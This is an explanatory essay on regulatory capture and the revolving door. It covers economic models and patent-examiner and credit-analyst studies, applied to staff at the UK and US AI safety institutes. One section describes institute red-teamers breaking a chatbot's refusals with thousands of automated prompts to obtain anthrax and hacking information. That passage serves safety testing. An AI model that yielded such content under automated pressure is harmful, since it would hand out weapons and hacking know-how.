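# The revolving door: evidence from regulators and lessons for AI safety institute staff

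## What the revolving door is and what AI safety institutes do

The revolving door is the movement of staff, in either direction, between a government body and the firms it oversees. For example, a bank supervisor might take a job at a bank, or an engineer might leave a drug company to review drug applications for the government. These moves tend to be common where oversight needs specialised knowledge, because the people who have it mostly learned it in the industry or could earn more there.

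AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, are a recent case. The oldest date from 2023. They hire from the same small pool of researchers as the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone whose job is to try to break a lab's safeguards may well expect to apply for a job at that lab in a year or two. It is hard to observe directly whether that expectation makes the testing more lenient. Most of the evidence on whether job prospects affect scrutiny comes from patent examiners, credit analysts, securities lawyers and bank supervisors, whose decisions leave records that economists can count.

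### Three harms, and the rules against them

People may object to the revolving door for different reasons. One is that an official who hopes to join a firm may, while still in office, treat it more favourably than the facts of its case warrant, which this literature calls "leniency". This requires no bargain, and the firm may not even know that the official wants to work there. Leniency is hard to detect because much of an overseer's work consists of judgement calls, and a lenient call can look like a reasonable one.

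A separate worry is what officials can offer a new employer after they leave. They know whom to contact and which arguments are likely to persuade their former colleagues, and they may have confidential information about the new employer's competitors. At an AI institute, that information is probably more valuable than the contacts. A tester who has worked on unreleased models from several labs knows things about each that the others would like to know, including which attacks get past its safeguards.

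Staff may also bring a company's outlook with them. After ten years there, a person may sincerely share its view of which risks are serious and how much testing is reasonable. That view can affect their work even if they have no hope of returning, and it is difficult to separate from the expertise the government hired them for.

For the AI institutes, favours in office are the main concern. An institute's main job is to judge how capable or dangerous a model is, and a biased judgement could do more harm than no judgement, because it reassures people. Favours in office are also the harm whose existence is most in doubt, because a future employer might be impressed by a tough record rather than a lenient one. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether the prospect of a job makes staff more lenient or tougher.

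Governments have several tools for limiting these harms, and they do not all work on the same one.

| Tool | What it requires | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | The official stands aside from decisions about a firm in which he or she has an interest, including a firm he or she hopes to join | Favours in office |
| Waiting period | The former official lets a set time pass before starting the new job | Favours in office, because a delayed job is a weaker temptation; also inside information, which goes stale |
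| Contact ban | The former official may start the job at once but may not approach the old agency on the employer's behalf | Use of contacts at the old agency |
| Lobbying ban | The former official may start the job at once but may not lobby government, often well beyond the old agency | Use of contacts across government |
| Divestment | The official sells shares or other stakes in the firms concerned | Favours in office, where the motive is money already invested rather than a future job |

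Cooling-off rules are time-limited restrictions on what officials may do after leaving office. They include waiting periods, contact bans and lobbying bans. Only a waiting period delays the new job itself. A contact ban may still reduce the temptation to do favours for a future employer, but only to the extent that the employer would be paying for access to government. A lab that hires someone to do research loses little if the recruit cannot contact the ministry.

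Recusal most directly addresses favours in office, but it can come too late. A vague hope of working somewhere one day is much harder to declare than a job offer or an interview, and it may have been there for years. None of the five tools does much about an industry outlook, although recusal from a former employer's cases covers the most obvious situation.

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the British institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he divested his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and by May 2026 looked likely to reach $900 billion, so he gave up a large gain by selling.

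### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute that November, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government gave it its current name in February 2025.

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, designed to run "like a startup in the government". It has £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. It employs more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy staff, some of them from the national security agencies. Much of the technical staff comes from industry, and several of the leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google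 DeepMind. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, The New York Times reported, and many of the researchers turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some of them call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

The institute tests leading models before and after their release. Part of the work is red-teaming, in which staff try to make a model do what its developer has trained it to refuse. In one session that the newspaper's reporter watched in May 2026, four staff members tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused direct requests, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The red team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The team passes such findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the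 problem and reports back.

Other tests measure what a model can do when it complies with a request. The AI Security Institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. The institute publishes part of its research, including a mid-2026 finding that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months before them. It shares the rest privately with certain companies and government agencies.

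The institute also briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. It funds outside research through more than £15 million in grants.

### The American centre

The US body has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the name used below) (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

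The US center is much smaller than its British counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, gives the center's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. Its staff negotiate voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign models, help to write voluntary standards, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last duty makes the centre partly an advocate for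 the industry whose products it tests. Staff could therefore be sympathetic to the labs because of their job description, even if they don't hope to work there later.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American report from July 2026, is an example of the institutes' work. The two bodies tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the days between its release and the planned publication of its weights. On the same 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

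Numbers like these leave less room for favours than a general verdict would, but they still leave some, because someone has to choose the tasks, decide how long to let the model try, and write the summary.

### Access by consent

Neither institute can license a model, block its release or fine its developer. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Both therefore depend on the labs for access to models before public release, which is what they need most. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but held it back from release for fear of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it published findings six days after the announcement, but Anthropic could have refused it access.

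It is less clear how much the labs disclose beyond the model itself. The AI Security Institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the access covers safety measures but not training methods, though outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case.

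This dependence makes the revolving door harder to study. An institute that needs a lab's cooperation has a reason to stay on good terms with it even if none of the institute's staff want to work there, so job prospects would be only one possible explanation for any leniency. Because the institutes don't grant licences or impose fines, they could favour a lab only by working less rigorously or by softening what they say about it. For example, a tester might stop attacking a model's safeguards after two hours when six would have broken them.

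The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code.

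The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and keeps the AI Office's formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. An official who went easy on a future employer could still spare it a very large fine, so the AI Office resembles the agencies that economists have studied much more closely than UK AISI or CAISI does.

### CAISI at the end of 2026

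CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired the first in April and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while keeping his existing job. In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

Control of the centre has meanwhile shifted towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of 12 October by the news site The Information. According to that report, Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to co-manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The report added that the administration now planned to move three of the centre's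 senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but both describe efforts to have the centre's staff report to the White House. Critics quoted in the ABC News story fear that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

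The centre has also stopped publishing some of its work, though how much is disputed. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported order to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. The reported order came to light a week after an executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Members of Congress asked about the missing reports again in August. That month the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*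 (2026) found in September that the White House had not released the text.

The Associated Press overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on 23 July, six weeks after the reported order, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, appeared on 17 July. In early December, NIST's news list also included an item on GLM-5.2's successor, released in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what a person could do alone, open for comment until 22 February 2027. But the list had no assessment since June devoted to an American model. The reports on Chinese models include American systems only for comparison. The public therefore has recent CAISI verdicts on Moonshot and Z.ai but no comparable ones on OpenAI or Anthropic, where CAISI's staff are far more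 likely to look for work.

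## How the prospect of a private job could change an official's decisions

Economists wrote about captured regulators well before they wrote about regulators' careers. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, for instance because a licensing rule keeps out new rivals. In return, the industry gives political parties votes and resources, which can include jobs for party workers. Stigler guessed that legislators also get much of their reward outside politics. He suggested that many of them are lawyers because any business can send work to a congressman's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. He said little about the officials who apply the rules, except that creating a different kind of commission would require rewarding commissioners for something other than their services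 to the firms.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the argument into mathematics. His regulator wants the largest possible majority, M = n·f − (N − n)·h, where n is the number of voters, out of N, who benefit, f is the net probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator, and h is the net probability that anyone else opposes the regulator. Each further favour to an industry wins less support and provokes more opposition, so the regulator stops before the industry has everything it wants. This limit on capture depends on voters, and an official who hopes for a private job doesn't need their support to get it. Peltzman noted that a more general model could count jobs for former regulators as a direct benefit to the regulator, but he left them out of his own.

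### A job as an implicit bribe

Brezis and Weiss (1997), in *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions*, built their model around the private job. A legislator sets public-sector pay and how long officials must wait before joining the firm, the firm decides how much to promise a helpful official, and the official chooses to be lenient or conscientious. The firm also hires conscientious officials, because they have learned things it values, but it pays them only what their work is worth. It pays lenient officials a premium on top of that, which is in effect a bribe. So the fact that a firm employs a former regulator is not in itself evidence that the regulator did it a favour.

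The official chooses leniency if

expected income if lenient − best income if conscientious > β × (U₁ − U₀)

where U₁ is the public's welfare under conscientious regulation, U₀ is its welfare under lenient regulation, and β is the weight the official gives to the difference. The firm will pay the premium only if it costs less than the profit that leniency brings. Capture is therefore impossible if the firm's extra profit is smaller than the amount that would compensate the official for doing the job badly.

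A waiting period works in Brezis and Weiss's model because they assume that the official's future job is uncertain. The firm may go bankrupt or change its management, and the official may fall ill or get a better offer. A longer wait makes it less likely that the official ever takes the job, so the firm has to promise more money, and eventually the favour is not worth the price. If the job were certain, and the firm and the official discounted the future equally, the firm could make up for any delay by promising more, and only a lifetime ban would stop the exchange.

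### Why the same prospect could make an official stricter

In Brezis and Weiss's model, the firm pays extra only for leniency. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, considered a regulator whom a firm might also want to hire for other reasons, and found that the government could gain from letting regulators take industry jobs. One reason is that the skills that qualify someone for an industry job often make them a better regulator too. Another is that firms can't observe ability directly, so a regulator may enforce aggressively to demonstrate it.

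Che also found a possible benefit in collusion. A regulator who can sell their silence has a reason to search hard for information worth hiding. Some of the attempted deals will fail, and the government then benefits from the extra searching. This argument seems to matter less in practice than the other two, because it requires deals to fail fairly often, and a government would struggle to know how often they do.

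The effect depends a lot on what firms hire officials for. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), a study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes Che's model, in which a regulator can invest either in technical expertise or in connections with other officials. Ambitious officials will try to become good at enforcement if firms hire for expertise, but will spend more time networking and less on their cases if firms hire for connections.

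Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, found a different benefit in the regulation of public utilities. In his model, company managers and regulators serve limited terms and deal with each other repeatedly. If their terms end together, the company has very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and a revolving door can improve matters, provided that each side responds to what the other did before. The likely reason is that a utility cannot take back a power station after building it, and fears that the regulator will then hold prices down. A possible job gives the regulator a reason to treat the company fairly. This helps where fear of the regulator discourages useful investment, but it is a weaker argument for going easy on a safety inspection.

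### A worked example

An invented case shows how these incentives combine. An inspector has found a fault that warrants a formal finding, but only narrowly, so the inspector could let it pass. Any private job would be worth £200,000 more over the inspector's career than staying in government, and the inspector will get at most one offer. If anyone detects the leniency, the inspector loses £100,000 in future earnings.

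| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offer from the inspected firm | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of an offer from another employer | 10% | 25% |
| Expected gain from a private job | £80,000 | £70,000 |
| Expected loss from a 5% risk of detection | £5,000 | £0 |
| Net expected gain | £75,000 | £70,000 |

An inspector who cared only about money would let the fault pass. But the margin is only £5,000, so a fairly mild dislike of doing the job badly would stop them. The next table changes one number at a time.

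| Change | Lenient | Strict | Better-paid choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of detection rises from 5% to 15% | £65,000 | £70,000 | Strict |
| Strict inspector's chance with other employers rises from 25% to 30% | £75,000 | £80,000 | Strict |
| Strict inspector's chance with other employers falls from 25% to 10% | £75,000 | £40,000 | Lenient |
| Value of a private job falls from £200,000 to £80,000 | £27,000 | £28,000 | Strict |
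| Lenient inspector's chance with the inspected firm falls from 30% to 10% | £35,000 | £70,000 | Strict |

Higher private pay favours leniency here only because the lenient inspector is more likely overall to get an offer, at 40 per cent against 35. If strict inspectors were more likely to get one, higher private pay would favour strictness. We can therefore use the gap between public and private salaries to judge how strong the incentive is, but not whether it favours leniency or strictness.

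The last row matters most for the theory. The prospect of a job gives an inspector a reason to be lenient only if the firm is more likely to hire an inspector who helped it, and it isn't obvious why the firm would be.

### Why a firm would keep an unwritten promise

An inspector who is lenient in the hope of a job does the firm a favour before applying. No court will enforce a promise to return the favour, so the firm could hire someone better. An inspector who foresees this has no reason to be lenient. Brezis and Weiss address this problem in a footnote, arguing that a firm that breaks its promise to one regulator will get no cooperation from the next.

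De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) model that point in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*. A firm and a government deal with each other indefinitely, while the experts who inspect the firm's products each serve for one period. In each period, the firm seeks approval for a new product, which the government grants unless the expert reports that the product is unsafe. An expert who finds evidence of danger can sometimes hide it, which by itself leaves the expert worse off, but can't invent evidence against a safe product. After the report, the firm may offer the expert a job.

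If this happened only once, the firm would pay the expert no more than other employers would, whatever the report said. With repetition, future experts can see how the firm treated the ones before them. If it ever fails to reward a favourable report, all later experts report whatever they find. The firm has to weigh the salary it could save now against the favours it would lose later. The largest premium it can credibly promise is

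δq(1 − η)G ÷ (1 − δqη)

where G is the firm's gain from an approval, q is the probability that a product is unsafe, and η is the probability that the expert cannot hide the evidence. δ measures how much the firm cares about the next period's profits compared with this period's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For one diagram, De Chiara and Schwarz set G at 20, q at 0.5, η at 0.8 and the expert's cost of hiding evidence at 0.5. A short-sighted firm with a δ of 0.2 can then credibly promise a premium of only about 0.43, which is less than the expert's cost, so the expert reports honestly. At a δ of 0.9, the firm can promise about 2.8, more than five times the cost. The expert switches from reporting honestly to hiding evidence at a δ of roughly 0.23. De Chiara and Schwarz also interpret a high δ, more loosely, as frequent dealings between the firm and the agency, since the next chance to collect a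 favour then comes sooner.

A firm that promises a secret bribe loses nothing by keeping the money, because future experts can't see whether it paid. They can see whether it hired their predecessors, and the firm can say that it hired them for their skills, which may well be true. Nobody needs to propose a deal, because experts can learn what the firm rewards by watching where their predecessors went. Whistleblower protection and similar measures against bribery are of little use when there was no conversation to report.

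The argument requires future officials to know roughly what the job pays and what the person hired did to earn it. De Chiara and Schwarz think the first is realistic, because people in an industry can usually estimate a salary from a job title. The second seems more doubtful, because each report in their model is public and has a single author, whereas many agencies work in teams and keep their findings confidential. Colleagues may know who softened a report, but a newcomer probably won't, so the firm's reputation for rewarding leniency would be weaker than in the model.

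De Chiara and Schwarz compare three remedies. The government can pay experts a bonus for reporting danger, ban all of them from the industry, or ban only those whose reports favoured the firm. The conditional ban removes the reward for leniency while still letting some experts take their knowledge into industry, so in the basic model it always does better than the blanket ban. The United States already has a temporary version, which bars procurement officials from accepting pay from a contractor after they award it a contract above a certain value.

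But a conditional ban works only if an official's decisions clearly favour or hurt a firm. De Chiara and Schwarz note that a prosecutor's fine may be hard to classify as harsh or mild, and concede that a blanket ban may be the only effective tool in such cases. A conditional ban could also tempt a firm to neglect safety, because an unfavourable report would leave it free to hire the expert. Any ban has to cover more than one firm, since companies could otherwise take turns hiring officials who had helped other companies.

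### Where leniency is most likely

These models and the worked example point to four conditions that favour leniency.

An employer can reward a favour only if it sees the favour, or at least sees a result it likes and knows who was responsible. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the firm pays the premium for every favourable report, including those on products that were safe. This makes capture more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Teamwork is a bigger obstacle, because a firm that receives a mild report from ten people may not know which of them to reward.

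For the prospect of a job to influence a decision, the decision also has to leave room for judgement. An inspector who reads a number off a gauge has little to offer a future employer. In the numerical case above, with a δ of 0.9, if experts can hide the evidence in half of the unsafe cases instead of a fifth, the premium that the firm can credibly promise rises from about 2.8 to about 5.8, because the firm expects more favours in future.

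Leniency is more attractive when few other employers would value a strict record. In the worked example, cutting the strict inspector's chance of a job with other employers from 25 to 10 per cent raised the advantage of leniency from £5,000 to £35,000. De Chiara and Schwarz's model leaves out this effect because it assumes that the expert's report does not affect what other employers pay. The model may therefore overstate the risk of capture in professions where many employers compete for people with a reputation for rigour.

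Finally, mistakes have to be hard to detect. If a product later injures people, the government may withdraw the approval and punish the expert, which makes the favour worth less to the firm and riskier for the expert. This is a weak deterrent where harm is rare or slow to appear. The employer still needs to see the favour, which is in some tension with this condition, but a firm often knows its own faults better than the inspector's supervisor does, so it can recognise an omission that nobody else will notice.

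### Three hypotheses and their predictions

Two of the three hypotheses that researchers usually test are the quid pro quo hypothesis and the human capital hypothesis. Under the first, officials treat firms leniently in the hope that the firms will hire them, which deHaan and colleagues call "rent seeking". Under the second, officials work harder and enforce more strictly because employers pay for proven expertise.

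Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, add the regulatory schooling hypothesis. On this view, complex or strict regulation raises the market value of people who learned it in government, so officials have a reason to favour more of it. The harm would then come from excessive regulation instead of leniency. Zheng, in *The revolving door*, calls a similar argument "market expansion".

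The human capital and regulatory schooling hypotheses are easy to confuse because both predict that officials will be strict. Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* uses "regulatory schooling" for the general idea that firms hire former regulators for their expertise. An official who builds human capital wants to look better than other candidates, while complex rules raise demand for everyone who understands them. A single inspector can do a lot to stand out but very little to make the rules more complex, so the schooling incentive should be strongest among senior staff and those who write the rules.

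| Hypothesis | Treatment of the future employer | Treatment of firms in general | Timing of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quid pro quo | More lenient, especially shortly before the official leaves | Unchanged, unless the official hopes for offers from many firms | Fewer moves to industry when enforcement is intense |
| Human capital | No special favour | Stricter, especially if the next employer has much use for the official's expertise | After the official has built a record that employers can judge |
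| Regulatory schooling | No special favour | More complex rules and stricter enforcement | More people join the agency, and more leave for industry, when enforcement is intense |

The predictions about timing are the weakest. Lucca and colleagues reason that if firms reward leniency, they should hire fewer regulators when enforcement is harsh. But firms under pressure also have a greater need for people who understand the agency, and might hire them even if some had earned their jobs through favours. The table's entry for human capital is little more than common sense.

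The predictions about strictness are more specific, but more than one can be true. An official could be strict with nine firms to build a reputation and lenient with a tenth, where he or she hopes to work. On average the official would look strict, so a study that compared only averages would support the human capital hypothesis and miss the favour. To detect it, researchers need to compare how the official treated the future employer with how he or she treated the other nine firms.

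## How the same official treats future employers and other firms: patents and credit ratings

A within-official comparison measures whether an official treats their future employer differently from other firms. Some officials are stricter than others, and strict officials may be more or less likely to leave for industry, but neither fact can explain why the same official treats two firms differently.

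A law firm with inventive clients will win more patents from every examiner, including the one it later hires, so researchers also need to know how the firm fares with other examiners. Suppose an examiner approves 80 per cent of applications from her future employer and 70 per cent of those from other firms, while her colleagues approve 66 and 62 per cent, respectively. Her gap is 10 points, which is 6 more than her colleagues' gap of 4. Her overall generosity and the overall quality of the firm's applications can't explain those 6 points.

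The comparison measures only relative treatment. An official who was unusually hard on every other firm would produce the same gap as one who was lenient toward the future employer. An official who was lenient toward all the firms, hoping that one of them would make an offer, might produce almost no gap.

### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) applied this comparison to the US Patent and Trademark Office. The main estimates stayed the same in the July 2024 revision.

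Patent examiners decide whether an inventor gets a patent. Many later become patent agents or attorneys, who file applications for inventors, so their future employers are mostly law firms rather than the companies behind the inventions. The 22 firms that hired the most examiners were all law firms, led by Finnegan Henderson with 48. After two years, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000. Patent agents can expect $100,000 or more in most cities, and patent attorneys can start at as much as $160,000.

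The core of a patent application is its claims, which define what the patent would stop other people from making or using. The office sends each application to an "art unit", a group of examiners who handle one narrow technology, such as the mechanical parts of disk drives. Assignment within the unit is close to random. Tabakovic and Wollmann base this on earlier work by Righi and Simcoe, who found that examiners specialise in particular technologies but not in especially valuable applications. An examiner therefore has little chance to pick easy cases from a favoured firm.

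The examiner usually rejects some or all of the claims at first. The applicant can then narrow them and try again, for a further fee. Almost any application can end in a patent if the applicant narrows the claims enough, so applicants generally abandon an application because the examiner insisted on claims too narrow to be worth having.

This leaves a lot to the examiner's judgement. A supervisor has to approve each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the approval as mostly a rubber stamp. The law firm also knows which examiner to credit for a favourable decision, because the cover sheet on the office's letters names both the examiner and the law firm. The sheet has no space for the name of the inventor's company.

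Tabakovic and Wollmann linked 1,023,669 applications from 2001 to 2015 to the patent office's public lists of registered agents and attorneys, using archived copies to trace where former examiners went. They left out examiners with more than ten years' service. Overall, 63 per cent of the applications led to a patent. Examiners who later became agents or attorneys handled about 7 per cent of the applications.

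Patent examiners' grant rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them than for other firms, after adjusting for the year, the examiner and the law firm. Without the adjustments for examiner and law firm, the gap was 11.9 points. These gaps amount to 12.6 and 17.6 per cent more patents. The standard error on the lower estimate implies a range of roughly 3 to 14 points, so the effect is clearly above zero but its size is uncertain.

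The examiners who left also had a grant rate for firms in general about 4.5 percentage points higher than those who stayed. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to treat this as evidence of capture because it compares different examiners. People who are enthusiastic about new inventions might well be more generous as examiners and also more likely to become patent attorneys.

### Whether the hope of a job explains the gap

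Tabakovic and Wollmann write the protection that examiner i gives to firm j as

yᵢⱼ = θxᵢⱼ + ηᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where x is how much the examiner wants to work at the firm, and η and ε together are the protection that the examiner believes the firm deserves. θ measures capture. The difficulty is η, the part of the examiner's good opinion of a firm that may go together with wanting to work there. If η varies much between firms, examiners will grant more patents to their future employers even when θ is zero.

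An examiner might sincerely admire one carmaker's inventions and later take a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann think such tastes matter less when the employers are law firms, and that an examiner in a narrow art unit has little chance to favour one technology over another. They also ran a more direct test, in which they dropped every application from the firm that hired the examiner and looked at applications from nearby firms that never did. Location matters a great deal to people looking for work, so an examiner who took a job in Chicago had probably considered other firms there.

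| Outcome | Firm that later hired the examiner | Other firms in the same ZIP code | Firms elsewhere in the same city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a patent, adjusted for examiner and for firm or city | 8.5 points higher | 5.0 points higher | 2.3 points higher |
| Words added to the shortest independent claim | 11.5 to 13.9 fewer | 4.7 to 8.5 fewer | 0.2 to 4.2 fewer |
| Later citations of the patent | 21 to 27% fewer | 6 to 8% fewer | 6 to 11% fewer |

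Loyalty to the firm that hired the examiner can't explain why neighbouring firms also did well. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann call this finding "somewhat stronger evidence" than the main result. It also counts against the possibility that firms simply hire examiners who happened to be generous to them, because the neighbours did not hire the examiner. The main estimate may be slightly too low, since the comparison group includes firms that the examiner hoped would make an offer.

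One weakness of the test is that examiners may have known lawyers at nearby firms socially and treated them kindly without wanting anything from them. Almost half of the examiners who became agents or attorneys stayed in the Washington area, where the patent office is.

The hiring cycle helps to show whether examiners favour future employers out of friendship or ambition, because friendships don't depend on the labour market. Law firms hired three times as many examiners in good years such as 2005 as in bad ones such as 2009. In years of strong private-sector job growth, examiners granted their future employers an average of 16 points more patents, against 7.4 points in weak years. The same pattern appeared for firms in the same city as the employer.

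This is probably the study's best evidence that career hopes influenced officials' decisions, although each yearly estimate is imprecise and there are only about 15 of them. The evidence is also weaker than Tabakovic and Wollmann suggested in an earlier account, *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, where they wrote that the leniency towards future employers "disappears" in slumps. In the 2024 revision, it falls by 7.4 points, or about half.

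Cause and effect might also run the other way. An examiner who happens to receive several good applications from a firm may grant them, come to respect the firm, and then apply to work there. To address this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked up where examiners had studied. Examiners who left tended to join firms near their old universities, and while at the patent office they had granted more patents to firms in those areas. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern, so loyalty to the area does not seem to be the reason.

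That test deserves less weight than the others until someone resolves a discrepancy in its reported sample. The revision reports 952,162 applications for the regression on examiners who left, but those examiners handled only about 7 per cent of the roughly one million applications in the main sample. Either the count or the description of the sample appears to be wrong.

### The quality of the extra patents

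A lenient examiner should also narrow a patent's claims less. During examination, applicants typically add about 65 words to their shortest independent claim, mostly qualifications that narrow it. When the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner, applicants added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words. Examiners also removed fewer claims from these applications, but the estimated difference falls from 1.4 claims to 0.4 after capping extreme values, so this is weaker evidence of leniency.

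Citations are more informative. Economists generally take frequent citation by later patents as a sign that an invention mattered. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations than other patents. This suggests that the examiners were not simply recognising good applications, since those patents should then have been at least as good as the others.

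The drop in citations is larger than lower standards for approval can easily explain. If an examiner's approval rate rises from 63 per cent to somewhere between 71.5 and 75 per cent, the extra patents make up 12 to 16 per cent of the firm's total. Even if nobody cited the extra patents, average citations would fall by only 12 to 16 per cent. The margin of error is wide enough to include a drop of that size, so lower standards may still explain all of it. But the future employers' applications may also have been weaker in some way that the regressions missed.

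A law firm's strength in a particular field is harder to rule out as an explanation. The firm may have good lawyers who win more patents in the examiner's field, and it may hire the examiner because it does so much work there. Adjusting for the firm accounts only for its average success across fields. The patents' low citation counts don't rule out this explanation either, because a good lawyer can get a weak application approved. Tabakovic and Wollmann repeated the analysis using only firms that hired at least one examiner, and the estimate barely changed, at 7.6 points. That addresses differences between firms that hire examiners and firms that don't, but not a firm's strength in one field. A more direct check would compare examiners in the same art unit who handled applications from the same law firm.

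Still, the lawyers' skill would also have to explain the results for neighbouring firms and why the gap is twice as large in good hiring years. The hope of a job explains both without further assumptions, and seems the more likely cause of much of the gap.

Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that examiners may avoid annoying people they are about to ask for a job. Leniency may not improve their chances of being hired. Law firms can read an examiner's responses to every firm's applications, and a clever examiner can show ability while granting a patent, much as a referee can point out a paper's flaws and still recommend publication. If examiners are lenient out of caution, capture could persist without the reputation for rewarding favours that De Chiara and Schwarz's model requires.

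### Credit analysts and their future employers

Credit rating agencies, such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch, grade how likely a borrower is to default. Their analysts resemble AI model evaluators more closely than patent examiners do, because analysts issue a technical judgement rather than grant or withhold a legal right. They can't fine the borrower or stop it from selling its debt. They also meet the borrower and get much of their information from it, as a model evaluator does with a lab.

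The lead analyst at Moody's may have room to favour a customer, even though a committee makes the final decision on a rating. The analyst runs the meetings with the customer, interprets the information and proposes the rating. In a study of corporate bonds, Fracassi, Petry and Tate attributed 30 per cent of the variation in the ratings of the same firm to differences between analysts.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. A company's rating might rise before the analyst leaves because its finances have improved, but then other agencies should raise their ratings too. The researchers therefore used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and compared how the gap between the analyst's ratings and the benchmark changed for the future employer and for other companies.

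The analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers before changing jobs, but Cornaggia and colleagues found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of the other companies they covered. The quid pro quo hypothesis predicts this pattern. The ratings of future employers also became less informative when checked against market-based measures of credit quality. If the analysts had rated these companies highly because they knew them unusually well and saw strengths that other agencies missed, the ratings should have become more informative.

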